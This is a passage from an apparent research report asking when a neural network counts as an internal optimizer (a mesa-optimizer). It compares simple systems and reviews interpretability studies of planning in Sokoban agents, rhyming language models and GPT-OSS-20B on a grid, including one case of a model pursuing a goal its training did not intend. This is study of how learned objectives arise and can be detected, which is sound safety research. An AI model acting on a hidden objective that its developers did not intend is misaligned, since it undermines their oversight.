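| Search program | Only before it reaches the answer | No |
| Trained network with fixed weights | No | No |
| Network and its training process | Probably | Yes |
| Lookup table and an author who maintains it | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the problem with counting the process that made a system as part of the system. Someone who maintains a lookup table will correct a damaged entry, and will rewrite the whole table if the display changes and she learns of it. By the same reasoning, nearly everything made on purpose belongs to a system that recovers and adapts. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, we have again found the network's purpose rather than a goal of its own. Kenton and colleagues accept the wider boundary because they think that simple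 agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That is plausible for the adding network, but it places the goal-directedness in gradient descent. Flint describes some systems as having an engine of optimization and an object that it optimizes. Here gradient descent is the engine and the network is the object.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that gradient descent itself is an agent by the definition in *Discovering Agents*, with the weights as what it controls. Another agreed that this follows but thought it was far from what people ordinarily mean by an agent. *Discovering Agents* also warns that if a model leaves out the variable where a decision really takes place, its method will label that variable's direct effects as decisions. During training, gradient descent chooses the weights and the weights determine the network's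 answers, so a model that leaves out the weights could lead us to mistake those answers for the network's decisions.

An auditor can often decide what to include in the system by checking which processes will keep running after release. Training is part of the system if the developer will continue to train the network on its users' behavior. If the weights will stay fixed, training is excluded, and the adding network is then neither an optimizing system nor an agent on these accounts.

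The same boundary gives worse results for the agent that learned to go to red objects in mazes. Suppose its weights are fixed and it plans by comparing routes, with a built-in assumption that the command "left" moves it left. If we swap the controls, it will keep planning with that assumption and walk into walls. It fails the adaptation test, even though with normal controls its search still works and it still pursues the wrong goal. Flint's definition would include this agent, because if someone moved it to another corridor, it would head for the red object again. But the definition would also include an agent that reaches red objects by reflex, without comparing routes.

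## What must happen inside a network for it to be an optimizer?

We have to look at how each maze agent chooses to tell the one that compares routes from the one that acts by reflex. The narrow definition of an optimizer requires this, but read literally it also covers the adding network. That network scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score, which amounts to a search through possible outputs. A mechanistic definition can therefore be as trivial as a behavioral one, unless we specify how the network computes the scores and what it does with them.

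### Picking the highest score

Every classifier works this way. An image classifier scores its labels, a language model scores tens of thousands of possible next words or pieces of words, and a line of code then picks one. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, find that the definition is loose in other ways too. A transformer's attention layer could be said to search, since it scans many inputs and reweights them, and so could sparse linear regression, a routine statistical method. They consider this reading unhelpful but concede that it might technically fit the definition.

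In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett imagines a similar case, a small feed-forward network that has learned to collect keys in a maze. The network heads for any key in sight and otherwise follows the wall, but someone watching it might think that it searches for the best route to a key. The only selection it performs is taking the maximum over its outputs, and Barnett doesn't think this makes it an optimizer.

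Drawing the boundary just before the picking step, which isn't part of the forward pass, is a weak way to exclude such networks. The adding network would then produce scores without selecting anything, but we could build the picking step into it as a final layer without changing its answers. Moving the boundary would also decide a harder case, the deep Q-network, without any argument.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns to play a game by estimating each available action's Q-value, which is the reward the action will lead to if the agent plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In a forum discussion of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, a reader used the DQN to question the distinction between mesa-objectives and behavioral objectives. The reader argued that a trained DQN runs no search when it picks a move but still behaves as if it optimizes the game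 score, so we can describe its objective without looking inside the network.

One of the paper's authors replied that a DQN might be an optimizer, because it takes the argmax (the option with the highest value) of a function that represents its objective. Training selects the Q-values for predicting reward accurately, not for earning it. Methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a network directly to take actions that earn reward, and nothing in the resulting network has to represent the reward. The reader agreed that PPO might have been a better example. The author remained confused about DQNs and claimed only that we might plausibly want to call DQNs, but not PPO agents, optimizers.

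The adding network seems closer to the PPO agent, because training only pushed the correct answer's logit above the others and never required the logits to predict anything. But we can turn addition into a game with a single move, in which the player earns 1 for the correct sum and 0 for anything else. The perfect Q-function for this game is

Q(a, b, c) = (1/113) × (1 + 2 Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)),

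where the sum runs over all 56 frequencies k. At the correct answer the cosines add up to 56, so Q is 1. At every other answer they add up to −½, so Q is 0. A DQN could therefore learn this game by the same method as the adding network, with more frequencies and equal weights. Its outputs would be predictions of reward, and the adding network's would not, but neither would run a search that the other lacked. Whether the scores represent an objective and whether the system searches are separate questions, and the argmax doesn't settle the second.

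### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option and get feedback on how good it is before eventually outputting one. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A control process has to act as it goes. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies only one path, and each turn affects where it can go next. The narrow definition covers only selection.

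The adding network has every feature on Demski's list for selection. It can score any of the 113 answers, the scores rank the correct one first, no score affects another, and only the final answer matters. Demski describes this extreme, in which evaluation takes so little computation that a process can check every option and output the best one directly. He presents selection and control as rough clusters rather than formal definitions, so this isn't an error on his part, but we need further requirements.

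His examples of control include systems that the narrow definition leaves out. He describes plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals without appearing to represent a target anywhere. A guided missile might use a simple model of the world to track its target and then calculate its course from a formula. It would have an explicit objective but run no search, so it would have no goal in the narrow sense. A chess program involves both control and selection. It is a controller because every move in a real game matters, but it chooses each move by selecting among many that it tries out internally.

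In the discussion of the essay, one of the paper's authors said a reason for concentrating on selection was that a system that selects will still pick an output that scores well on its objective when given a very different input, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had fairly low confidence in this argument and thought a system might behave coherently in a wide range of situations without selecting anything.

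### Candidates and their scores

A search needs candidates, so we can require a system to represent them separately, either all at once or one after another. The lookup table fails because it retrieves 13 for 55 and 71 without involving any other answer. The thermostat also fails because it switches the heater on below a certain temperature without representing "on" and "off" as options. The adding network passes because each answer has its own logit and its own set of final weights. Gradient descent also passes, although it keeps only one candidate at a time.

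Candidate solutions can be hard to recognize in a larger network. According to *Searching for Search*, familiar search algorithms tend to generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to narrow the possibilities. But strong chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, and a network might use a similarly compressed code. It might also search through something other than complete solutions, such as the threats that any good plan has to deal with. An auditor who finds no complete plans therefore can't rule out that the network is searching.

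We can also require that the scores come from evaluating the candidates, not from an answer the system has already computed. The adding network fails this requirement. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, it reaches the point at 102.9 degrees before it considers any candidate. Dividing that angle by the 51.4 degrees of each step already gives the answer, 2. The final weights only compare this point with the stored position of each candidate.

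The program that searches through all the answers needn't compute the sum. To add 55 and 71 modulo 113, it can subtract 55 from each candidate, also modulo 113, and check whether 71 is left. Candidate 12 leaves 70 and candidate 13 leaves 71, so the program finds the answer, 13, by trying it. The difference between the program and the network is small in this case, because checking a sum is about as much work as computing one. The difference is larger for tasks where checking an answer is easier than computing it. For example, we can test whether a number is the square root of 2 by squaring it, without knowing the root beforehand.

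This verdict also stands under the account by He and colleagues, in which the noisy scores of many neurons add up to the answer and no single neuron holds the sum, because no neuron's output depends on which candidate the network is scoring. The candidates differ only in their final weights, and by that stage the neurons together already determine the position of a + b.

A commenter on Demski's essay gives an example of a problem that requires no search. If a hot tub is at 60 °F and should be at 102 °F, no sequence of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough. The commenter argues that we search when we don't yet know how our actions lead to what we want. Once the adding network has grokked, it has a direct method, and its 113 scores are a way of reading out the result.

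This requirement is hard to check for a DQN. A standard DQN takes in the game state and produces all its Q-values in one pass, much as the adding network produces its logits. It might predict the outcome of each action and score those outcomes, or it might recognize a familiar situation and give a high value to the move that usually works there.

### From scores to choices

The scores must also cause the choice. We can test this by changing a score and seeing whether the choice changes. If we raise the logit for 50 far enough, the adding network's answer to 55 and 71 becomes 50, so the network passes this test.

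Other systems contain scores that play no part in the choice, so an auditor could find an explicitly represented objective that has no effect on what the system does. The square-root program in *The ground of optimization*, for example, calculates (x² − 2)² at each step and stores the result in a variable called "objective", but no later line uses that variable. The program would still find the root if someone overwrote the variable with any number, because each new estimate depends only on the slope, which the program calculates separately.

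The names in a program's code can also mislead readers about whether it maximizes or minimizes a quantity. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Evan Hubinger about a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which measures the length of a path, and a function called "my_maximizer". Because of a programmer's mistake, the function returns the minimum, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's mesa-objective is the negative of the one named in the code. An intervention would support the same conclusion, since raising a path's score would make the program less likely to choose it.

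The same problem affects probes, which are classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity, for example to detect concepts such as king safety in the chess-playing program AlphaZero. *Searching for Search* points out that such a probe might instead detect something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board, and that even correctly detected information may not influence the move.

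We can also ask whether a system chooses better when it does more computation. If we stop the search program after 57 of its 113 candidates, it will have found the right answer for about half of all pairs. Near the square root of 2, each step of Flint's program removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, so the error halves about every 43 steps. A chess program usually plays better if it looks further ahead. The adding network, however, makes only one pass, and running it again gives the same logits.

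Improvement with more computation is evidence of a search, but we shouldn't require it. A commenter on Demski's essay describes a program that minimizes a function by solving algebraically for the point where its slope is zero. For (x − 3)², the slope is 2(x − 3), so the program returns 3 without iterating. Conversely, a program that calculates π gets more accurate with more computation but isn't choosing anything.

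A network might also be limited to searching within a fixed number of layers. Hobbhahn and Peigné argue that this limit makes a tidy search algorithm unlikely in a feed-forward network. A network with n layers might manage only n steps of tree search, and it would need a separate copy of the procedure for each step because information can't return to an earlier layer. They expect a messy mixture of heuristics and search-like elements instead. To show how well a network can do without explicit tree search, they report that the go program AlphaGo Zero has a rating of 3,055 with its tree search switched off, which they say is higher than that of the best human players. A language model that writes out its reasoning can do more steps, since each new word takes another forward pass.

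### Changing the objective

If a system contains a search, we might expect to be able to change its objective without rebuilding the rest. *The ground of optimization* calls an optimizing system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it different targets. For example, changing a few memory registers could make a robot carry a vase to a different place. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley can't be retargeted this way. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of the leaves it grows would require editing the genetic code in all its cells at once.

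The adding network seems to pass this test easily. At frequency k, it represents the sum as the angle 2πk(a + b)/p. If we rotate this angle by 2πk/p at every frequency, the logit for c becomes

Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b + 1 − c)/p),

which is highest when c is a + b + 1. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the rotation at frequency 1 is 51.4 degrees and takes the point from 102.9 degrees, the position of 2, to 154.3 degrees, the position of 3. The rotations at frequencies 2 and 3 are 102.9 and 154.3 degrees. The network now gives 3 to candidate 3 and −0.5 to all the others, so the margin is the same as before. The rotations have to match the frequencies. If we rotate all three by 51.4 degrees, candidate 2 stays ahead with 1.87, and candidate 3 gets 1.40.

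Another edit has the same effect without relying on the cosine formula, which only approximates the real network's logits. With p = 113, we can give each number x the embedding that belonged to x + 57. This raises both inputs by 57 and their sum by 114, which equals 1 modulo 113. Because the original network was right on all 12,769 pairs, the edited one outputs a + b + 1 modulo 113 on every pair.

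*Searching for Search* asks whether we could make a network trained on addition answer that 2 + 2 = 5 without destroying its ability to do math. A rotation does this, but it also makes every other sum one too high, so 2 + 3 becomes 6. The network is as competent as before, and a small edit has changed its target. But this doesn't suggest that the network is searching, because we could do the same to a lookup table with a line of code that adds 1 to each answer.

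Retargeting therefore has to work for a wide range of objectives. Rotations by other amounts give a + b + 2, a + b + 3 and so on, for 113 objectives in all, but they can't give products. The pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same sum but different products, so a network that keeps only the sum can't give the right product for both. To convert the lookup table from sums to products, we would have to change 12,657 of its 12,769 entries, while the search program would only need a plus sign changed to a multiplication sign in its scoring rule.

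The one-line program "(a + b) % 113" is just as easy to convert, even though it runs no search. To exclude it, we can require that the new objective come as a rule for scoring candidates rather than a method for computing the answer. Suppose we ask for a number c whose square leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 113. The search program can use this rule as it stands, without a method for finding square roots modulo 113. For 55 and 71 it finds 37, because 37² is 1,369, which leaves a remainder of 13. The one-line program can't use the rule until someone works out such a method.

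The adding network can meet even this demand to a limited extent. We can replace the final weights for each c with the original weights for the remainder of c². The logits for 37 and for 76, whose square also leaves 13, then tie for the highest. Together with the picking step, the edited network runs a small search, since nothing in it identifies 37 before it scores the candidates. But we had to square all 113 candidates in advance, and the network can compare the squares only with a + b. For objectives that depend on anything else about the inputs, we would have to rebuild the earlier stages.

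### General-purpose search

The researcher John Wentworth makes the range of objectives central. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines "general-purpose search" as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. He argues that such a process needn't generate complete plans and discard the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first find a free hour in the calendar, then pick the store closest to where they will be, and leave the exact route for later.

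Wentworth also gives a reason to expect training to produce retargetable searches even when the overall goal never changes. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can look for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. Each of these is a smaller search with its own target, and one procedure that accepts any target takes less space than a separate procedure for each. He expects training to favor compact solutions.

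Critics have objected that this definition of search is too broad. One pointed out that it seems to include lookup tables, and the reply was that a general search excludes methods that work for only a few problems. Another gave the example of Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, which accepts a huge range of problems but calculates each solution directly, without evaluating any possibilities. The second critic seems right under the narrow definition, which refers to searching through a space of candidates. A method that handles a wide range of objectives doesn't meet that definition unless it also scores candidates.

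It is also unclear how well a system has to perform after its goal is changed. The chess engine Stockfish is about as clear an example of search as we have, but its search uses specialized rules for judging whether a position is winning. If we asked it to end up with as many pawns as possible, those rules would no longer help, and its search would become much less efficient. Wentworth expects this problem to be limited because he thinks shortcuts usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide on a road trip whatever the destination.

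Both are probably right about their own examples, since a new destination leaves the kind of problem unchanged, while collecting pawns is a different aim from winning. A reasonable requirement is that the system do clearly better on the new objective with its search than without it. Requiring it to do as well as it did on the original one would exclude most efficient searches, because they are efficient partly through knowledge of one task.

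### Would people qualify?

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of mesa-optimizers, with evolution as the base optimizer. Barnett objects that humans clearly don't meet their definition. He suggests that we usually consider at most three or four alternatives when we make a decision, and that most of the effort goes into coming up with them. He sees little reason to think that we compare them using an explicit objective function. By "explicit" he means that someone could easily extract the objective, and he predicts that extracting a coherent one from a human brain will be very difficult. Someone who lists every possible action in a spreadsheet with its cost and picks the cheapest would meet the definition, but people don't usually act this way.

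Others replied that occasional search is enough. One commenter describes a prisoner who spends 23 hours a day reading, working and socializing, and one hour looking for ways to escape. Most of his behavior resembles that of a prisoner who never thinks about escaping. But five layers of security that are each 90% reliable may not hold him, because he can look for a plan that defeats all five at once. The commenter concludes that we should ask whether a search explains some significant part of a system's behavior, rather than all of it.

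Hubinger gives a similar answer on AXRP. Searching before every movement would take far too much computation, but people clearly do search and plan sometimes, and they may use search to revise the habits they follow the rest of the time. He considers humans real but "relatively non-central" examples of optimizers. Filan asked whether someone who plans to play go and then plans moves is an optimizer that contains another optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the person probably uses the same machinery for both, with different objectives at different times.

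People therefore meet some requirements better than others. They can pursue an enormous range of goals, the ability Wentworth uses to introduce general-purpose search, but they seldom lay out complete candidates and score them. Hobbhahn and Peigné use a chess grandmaster with one second per move to show how gradual the transition from heuristics to search can be. In that second, the grandmaster probably relies on heuristics that came from years of deliberate search but aren't themselves a search. With more time, the grandmaster will compare lines of play. Barnett's objection is a good reason not to require complete candidates or an easily extracted objective, but it is not a reason to stop distinguishing moves chosen by heuristics from moves chosen by comparing lines.

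### Six systems compared

The requirement that a system have separate candidates, and scores that decide between them, comes from Hubinger and colleagues and from Demski. The requirement that it accept new objectives comes from Flint and Wentworth. This report adds three refinements: the scores must not come from an answer already computed, making better choices when given more computation counts as evidence of search, and new objectives must be given as scoring rules. None of these authors combines the requirements into one test.

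In the table, a system counts as an optimizer if it meets every requirement other than improvement with more computation, which is only evidence of optimization. For the adding network and the DQN, the system includes the step that picks the highest score.

| System | Has separate candidates | Scores them by evaluating them | Scores decide the choice | Improves with more computation | Accepts new objectives | Optimizer? |
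|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Modular-addition network | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only those based on a + b | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | Only new temperatures | No |
| DQN agent | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | Depends on its internals |
| Gradient descent on a square root | Yes, one at a time | Yes, by their slope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
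| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some loss of efficiency | Yes |

The two unclear entries for the DQN are related. If the network scores predicted results, we might be able to change its objective by replacing the part that does the scoring. If it only associates situations with values, the reward is mixed into everything it has learned, and we would have to retrain it to change its objective.

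## What have researchers found inside networks that seem to plan?

Researchers have searched several trained networks for the kind of process that, if found in the DQN, would settle its unclear entries. The best evidence of planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid. The network builds routes, weakens those that run into obstacles and chooses among the rest, although nobody programmed it to do so. The evidence that language models plan is weaker and partly conflicting.

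### Reading a plan and editing it

Most of these studies start by training probes on a network's internal activity, but a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. The adding network's embedding, for example, contains enough information to identify both inputs, so a sufficiently flexible probe could learn to output their product, which the network never computes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the model's output many steps ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

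Editing the network's activity is a stronger test. Researchers can set part of the activity to zero (ablation), add a pattern to it (steering) or replace it with activity from another run (patching). If the behavior then changes as they predicted, the information there affects what the network does.

Even a successful edit doesn't show that the network represents an objective. Suppose a delivery robot follows a stored list of turns. We could read the route from its memory, change one turn and watch it take a different street. But the robot doesn't compare routes, and nothing in it represents where the parcel should go. To show that a network is an optimizer in the narrow sense, we would also need to know how it arrived at its plan and what would have led it to choose another.

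### Look-ahead in chess and regression in a transformer

Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note that the chess study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. A network that represents a later move might be comparing lines of play, or it might have recognized a familiar sequence.

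In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers perform linear regression on the examples in their input, and that this literally makes them mesa-optimizers for the regression loss.

Suppose the input pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the task is to predict what goes with 3. A linear model predicts y = wx. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. If w starts at 0, the slope of the loss is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so a step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 raises w to 1. The slope is then −5, so the second step raises w to 1.5, and the third raises it to 1.75. The model's predictions for 3 after these steps are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and further steps would bring them closer to 6.

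Attention suits this calculation because it computes weighted sums of earlier items. After one step, the prediction for a new x is 0.1 × (2 × 1 × x + 4 × 2 × x), a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by the product of its own input and the new one. Several layers could carry out several steps. The transformer's own weights would stay fixed, and only w, which exists in its activity, would change.

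Like the program that finds the square root of 2, a transformer that did this would be an optimizer because it would keep one candidate and improve it using the slope of a loss. A single step from w = 0 is a doubtful case, since it amounts to a fixed formula. The objective is harmless because it only requires fitting the examples in the input. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) objects that this isn't agentic behavior, which is true, but the narrow definition doesn't require agency.

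### Plans in a Sokoban network

Solving Sokoban is closer to what people usually mean by planning. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues used an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

Their network was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, in passes called ticks. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the grid. The network learned from rewards through model-free training, which means that nobody gave it a model of how moves change the board or a procedure for planning with one.

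Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether and from which direction the player would next enter each square, and whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Their main probes used only the network's 32 numbers for that square. These probes did far better than probes given only the raw board, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict its own moves. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes one was missing.

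They also watched these routes change. In one level, the decoded route first took an obvious path that was blocked, then a longer path that worked. In another, the network changed which target it would push a box to. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but the researchers selected them and describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

They then made the player stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans became steadily more accurate during that time. The researchers measured accuracy against what the network later did, not against the best solution, so the improvement may show only that the network was settling on a decision. But extra time also helps DRC networks solve puzzles. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the solve rate improves by 4.7% when the network receives the first view of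 the board ten times. Bush and colleagues found that this benefit emerged during training along with the decodable plans.

To test whether the plans affect play, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for a direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the network then solved the level by the long route, with results for patterns from randomly initialized probes for comparison.

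| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Even random probes sometimes sent the player the long way, and their results varied widely. The trained probes did much better, especially for the player's route.

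These edits show more than changing the delivery robot's list would, because the researchers marked only the start of the long route and the network had to work out the rest. But a trial counted as a success only if the boxes still ended up on the targets. The edits therefore changed how the network reached its usual result, without testing whether anything inside it represents that result as an objective.

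### How the network builds and rejects routes

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC network with the same number of layers and ticks, trained on 10 × 10 boards. They traced much of the planning process to individual weights. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square, and 59 of them represent routes. If the channel for "box goes right" is strongly active at a square, the network will later push a box right from that square.

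The network starts with short pieces of route beside the boxes and targets. Weight patterns that the researchers call plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the route, weakening it until an alternative can replace it. When two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one prevails.

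In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon shut off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network represents competing candidate routes and that their relative strength determines which one stays active.

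The researchers also erased what particular channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 route channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels can't fully explain the difference.

Knowing the individual channels also made the edits more reliable. The researchers tried to make the network choose a different next move in 10,000 situations. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the player's movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the move.

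Activity spreading through a grid can be a search, even though water spreading through pipes is not. Ordinary route-finding programs spread outward from a starting point until they reach the destination, and we call that a search. The Sokoban network also evaluates its candidates in the required sense, because pieces of route gain or lose strength according to what they run into, before the network settles on a complete solution.

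Taufeeque and colleagues go further and conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. They compare the route channels to Q-values, because targets contribute positive activity, obstacles contribute negative activity, and both spread along the routes.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so a short solution received more reward than a long one. But the values in the route channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The network takes short routes because they connect sooner. For example, if each end of a route grew by one square per tick, a gap of six squares would close after three ticks and a gap of ten after five. By then, the shorter route might have suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths.

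An observer would therefore include "use few steps" in the network's behavioral objective, but the route channels contain no score for the number of steps. The network does output an estimate of its future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably computes this by counting active squares. But a separate output determines the move, so the estimate isn't evidence that the network chooses routes by their length.

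There is thus better evidence that this network searches than that it has an explicit objective. Its preference for targets is spread over the weights that start routes at targets and stop them at obstacles, rather than contained in a separate rule that scores finished solutions. The network works with new target positions on every board, much as a thermostat works with new temperature settings. A harder test would be to give it a different aim, such as gathering the boxes in one corner, and see whether the same mechanism could find routes for that.

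Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism, with plan extension kernels and competition between directions, in four other copies of the network from separate training runs. They also got the original network to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the kernels by a factor of 1.4, which kept longer routes stable. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network of a different design. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

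### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it might represent a later word before writing it. Anthropic researchers looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A feature is a pattern of activity that seems to stand for one concept. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" became active at the beginning of the second line. The line ended in "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed this feature, and in "habit" when they suppressed only the feature for "rabbit".

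The edit also affected the words before the rhyme. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount that with "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model had therefore used the future word to choose earlier ones. They also point out that this evidence comes from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't examine.

"Rabbit" and "habit" look like separate candidates, which a search requires. But the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out a line for each word and compared the lines. The sound of "grab it" might have activated both words, and the carrot might have activated "rabbit" more strongly.

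Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans only if its representation of a future word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). This is a stricter test than whether the future word can be decoded. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant".

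The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest two always chose "a". The researchers then found features for the planned word and showed that they influenced the article before it. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped where the models had failed.

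The models did less planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for its rhyme and strengthened those for another. Larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. But when the researchers removed the last word from the old and new second lines, the steered model completed both with the new rhyme about equally often, so the earlier words in the new line didn't lead to that rhyme any better. The researchers conclude that the models plan forward in couplets but show little backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words before it.

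Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models, and call implicit planning a universal mechanism that appears from one billion parameters upward. They had each model write the second line of a rhyming couplet, then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to complete the line. Every model used the original type of rhyme more often than chance. When they steered the models toward a different rhyme and repeated the test, the models completed the resulting lines with the new rhyme at close to the rate without steering.

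The disagreement probably comes partly from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, so it could produce the new rhyme even if the earlier words in the line did little to prepare for it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any preparation had to come from the second. Their test can therefore detect weaker preparation, but subject matter is also more likely to affect the results. A line about sunset might lead to "night" whether or not the model had planned a rhyme.

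The location of an edit also matters. Suppose the first line ends in "fright", and researchers change the activity at that word to resemble the activity at "rain". If the second line then rhymes with "rain", the edit may only have changed what the model retrieves from the first line when it produces the rhyme. The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier words.

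Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the line break with the last word of the first line in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and much better than at the words that followed. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but the same replacement at the last word of the first line worked well in those models.

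In two of the three models, probes could read the rhyme at the line break, but it had almost no influence on what the models wrote. Someone who had used only probes would have concluded that all three planned in the same way. The 63% figure is uncertain because it comes from five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. But Maar and colleagues found a similar division among 23 models, where steering at the line break had pronounced effects only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

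A failed edit can also mislead, because some components may have a measurable effect only when edited together. Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of attention heads one at a time at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and found no measurable effect. When they replaced the outputs of five heads together, the other rhyme appeared 46% of the time.

These experiments changed which word the model wrote toward, but they didn't identify what makes it produce lines that rhyme. A model could learn to select a suitable word in advance and write toward it without any rule that scores finished lines.

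### A language model on a grid

The gap between reading and editing is widest in Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes collected a useless key on its way across a grid. In another test, the key lay on one of two equally short routes. The model picked it up in 67.3% of attempts, while an indifferent agent would do so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could work as a reflex or as part of an objective, and we can't tell which from the detours alone.

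Probes identified the contents of about 70% of the squares from activity recorded before the model began its written reasoning. They located walls imprecisely, but on average placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. A linear probe reached only 39.1% accuracy on grids where a more flexible one reached 75.7%, so decoding the map well took more than a linear probe.

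Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's mistakes against its decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid with the goal diagonally away from the agent, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so about half of all mistakes would be right even on an unrelated map, though walls would lower that share.

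Other probes predicted the model's moves. The best one identified the next move 66.5% of the time using activity from after the written reasoning and 41.5% using activity from before it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Activity from before the reasoning was more informative about the next five moves together. The probe used it to get all five right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore had some information about its later moves before it wrote anything, but usually not enough for the probe to recover a complete route.

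The researchers also patched in activity from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at a time, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The first is close to giving the model a different grid, and the second is close to giving it a different answer, so neither shows that the model uses the map the probes found. Arghal and colleagues describe the causal link as an open challenge.

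GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it moves, so researchers can look for a search in that text as well as in the network's internal activity. The model could write down two routes, count the steps in each and choose the shorter one, even if no single forward pass compared them.

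## Do safety arguments need internal search, or is goal-like behaviour enough?

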